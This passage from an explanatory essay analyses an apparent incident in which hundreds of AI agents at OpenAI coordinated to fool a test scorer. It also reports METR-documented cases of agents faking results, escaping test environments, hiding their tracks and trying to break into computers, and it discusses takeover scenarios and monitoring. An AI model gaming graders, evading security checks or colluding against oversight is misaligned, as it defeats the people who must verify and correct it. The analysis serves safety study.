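Cotra believes this indifference to people could easily change. The agents had taken their ideas about the scorer from the paper on ExploitGym. Cotra thinks that if they had read there that people would check the transcripts, they would probably have begun an equally ambitious effort to fool people. The same models can write to a customer or advise someone on a family quarrel, so they know a lot about how people think. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks when the checks blocked their next move.

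An experiment could help settle this disagreement. A developer could give agents the same impossible tests in a fully simulated setting and tell half of them that a program would check their work and the other half that a person would. If the second half tried to mislead the person, Cotra would be right that the July agents' openness depended on what they believed about the scorer. If those agents instead became more honest or gave up, the July evidence would be more reassuring.

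The attack faded after many of the agents' runs stopped together on 12 July, which also counts against the alarming reading. A group that disappears when someone else's software ends its members' runs is hardly beyond human control. But nobody seems to have ended those runs to stop the attack, so its end was as much luck as control. The work the group left behind was also still useful to other agents a week later.

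### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before July, the broadest evidence about how AI agents misbehaved inside the companies that developed them came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results, leaving their test environments or covering their tracks.

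As Cotra describes them, even the most ambitious of these incidents lasted only hours and showed little sign of lasting, independent goals. In one, a model accidentally crashed part of the system that supplied its test questions, then tried several ways of breaking into METR's computers to get it running again. This behaviour was alarming, but it involved a single agent trying to continue its test.

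The events of July differed from the earlier incidents in some respects. Agents pursued projects for days instead of hours, hundreds of them did so together, and some worked for others to their own detriment. This showed that agents can sustain a forbidden project, though the earlier incidents might have suggested otherwise.

However, the July agents' main goals still depended on their task. The best evidence that they had independent goals is their willingness to help one another, but that willingness was fairly weak and may have come from training in teamwork. The July agents kept up a shared effort for much longer than the earlier incidents suggested was possible, but it is still unclear whether agents have lasting goals unrelated to their assigned work.

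### Could institutions slow the process down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both the idea that superintelligence is about to remake society and the idea that little needs to change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how soon AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call for institutional reform and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

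This matters most for the end of Cotra's scenario. A hidden group of agents couldn't take over an army that hadn't handed its weapons and planning to AI, and armies may be slow to do so. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The July agents' task had a checkable answer, with a flag to submit and a scorer to fool. Keeping a secret organisation going among thousands of employees for months would be much more open-ended.

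An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related case against extraordinary government intervention, such as restrictions on what companies can release. It discusses the disadvantages of such measures and ways to improve resilience without them, and tries to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Slow institutions offer less protection at the start of the scenario, which takes place inside a single AI company. AI companies are among the quickest to hand work to AI, and Cotra argues that competition pushes them to do so as fast as they can. A hidden group could therefore establish itself long before the rest of society had changed much. Cotra and Kapoor's group may disagree more about what would follow than about whether this could happen. People would have time to find the group and recover if most important work still depended on them and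 their organisations, but the group would have far more power if governments already relied on the company's models.

### An open platform or a laboratory

The message board inside OpenAI was much closer to the dangerous case than Moltbook, which is what many people picture when they think of an AI community.

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's July message board |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several, from different companies | About 95% of agents ran the same research model |
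| Purpose of the agents' work | Mostly posting, or promoting something for an owner | Passing a hard test, often an impossible one |
| Computing power | Whatever each owner provided | Provided by a leading AI company |
| Nearby systems | Mostly the owners' own files and accounts | The company's research infrastructure |
| Route to later models | Public posts that might enter training data | Material on internal systems, which agents running another model found |
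| Who could stop the agents | Thousands of separate owners | One company |

The agents inside OpenAI had a strong shared reason to cooperate, which Moltbook's agents generally lacked. The OpenAI agents were also mostly copies of one model, so if one was willing to break a rule, others probably were too, and they were close to the computers that run and train future models. Cotra considers a leading AI company the best place for an AI to gain power, because it has an enormous supply of computing power and its newest models are more capable than anything available outside.

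An open platform could be worse in one respect. OpenAI was able to shut down all its agents, but no single owner could do that on Moltbook. Closing the site would have ended the conversation but left the agents running. If agents there ever took up a harmful goal and saved it in their memory files, thousands of people would have to check their own machines. Patel worries that agents running on poorly protected computers could compete to survive and spread, with the most persistent gradually becoming dominant.

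For now, though, models that anyone can download are less capable than the best ones inside AI companies. Cotra expects that by the time downloadable models can carry out something like the July attack, the companies' models will be able to do far more. Patel sees an advantage in having many different models, because one with a different origin might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that much weaker models could keep the most advanced ones in check.

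The German wiki shows that the two settings aren't always distinct. The agents met on a public site, but they came from one company, had similar tasks and probably shared much of their training. In those respects they were more like the July group than like the agents on Moltbook.
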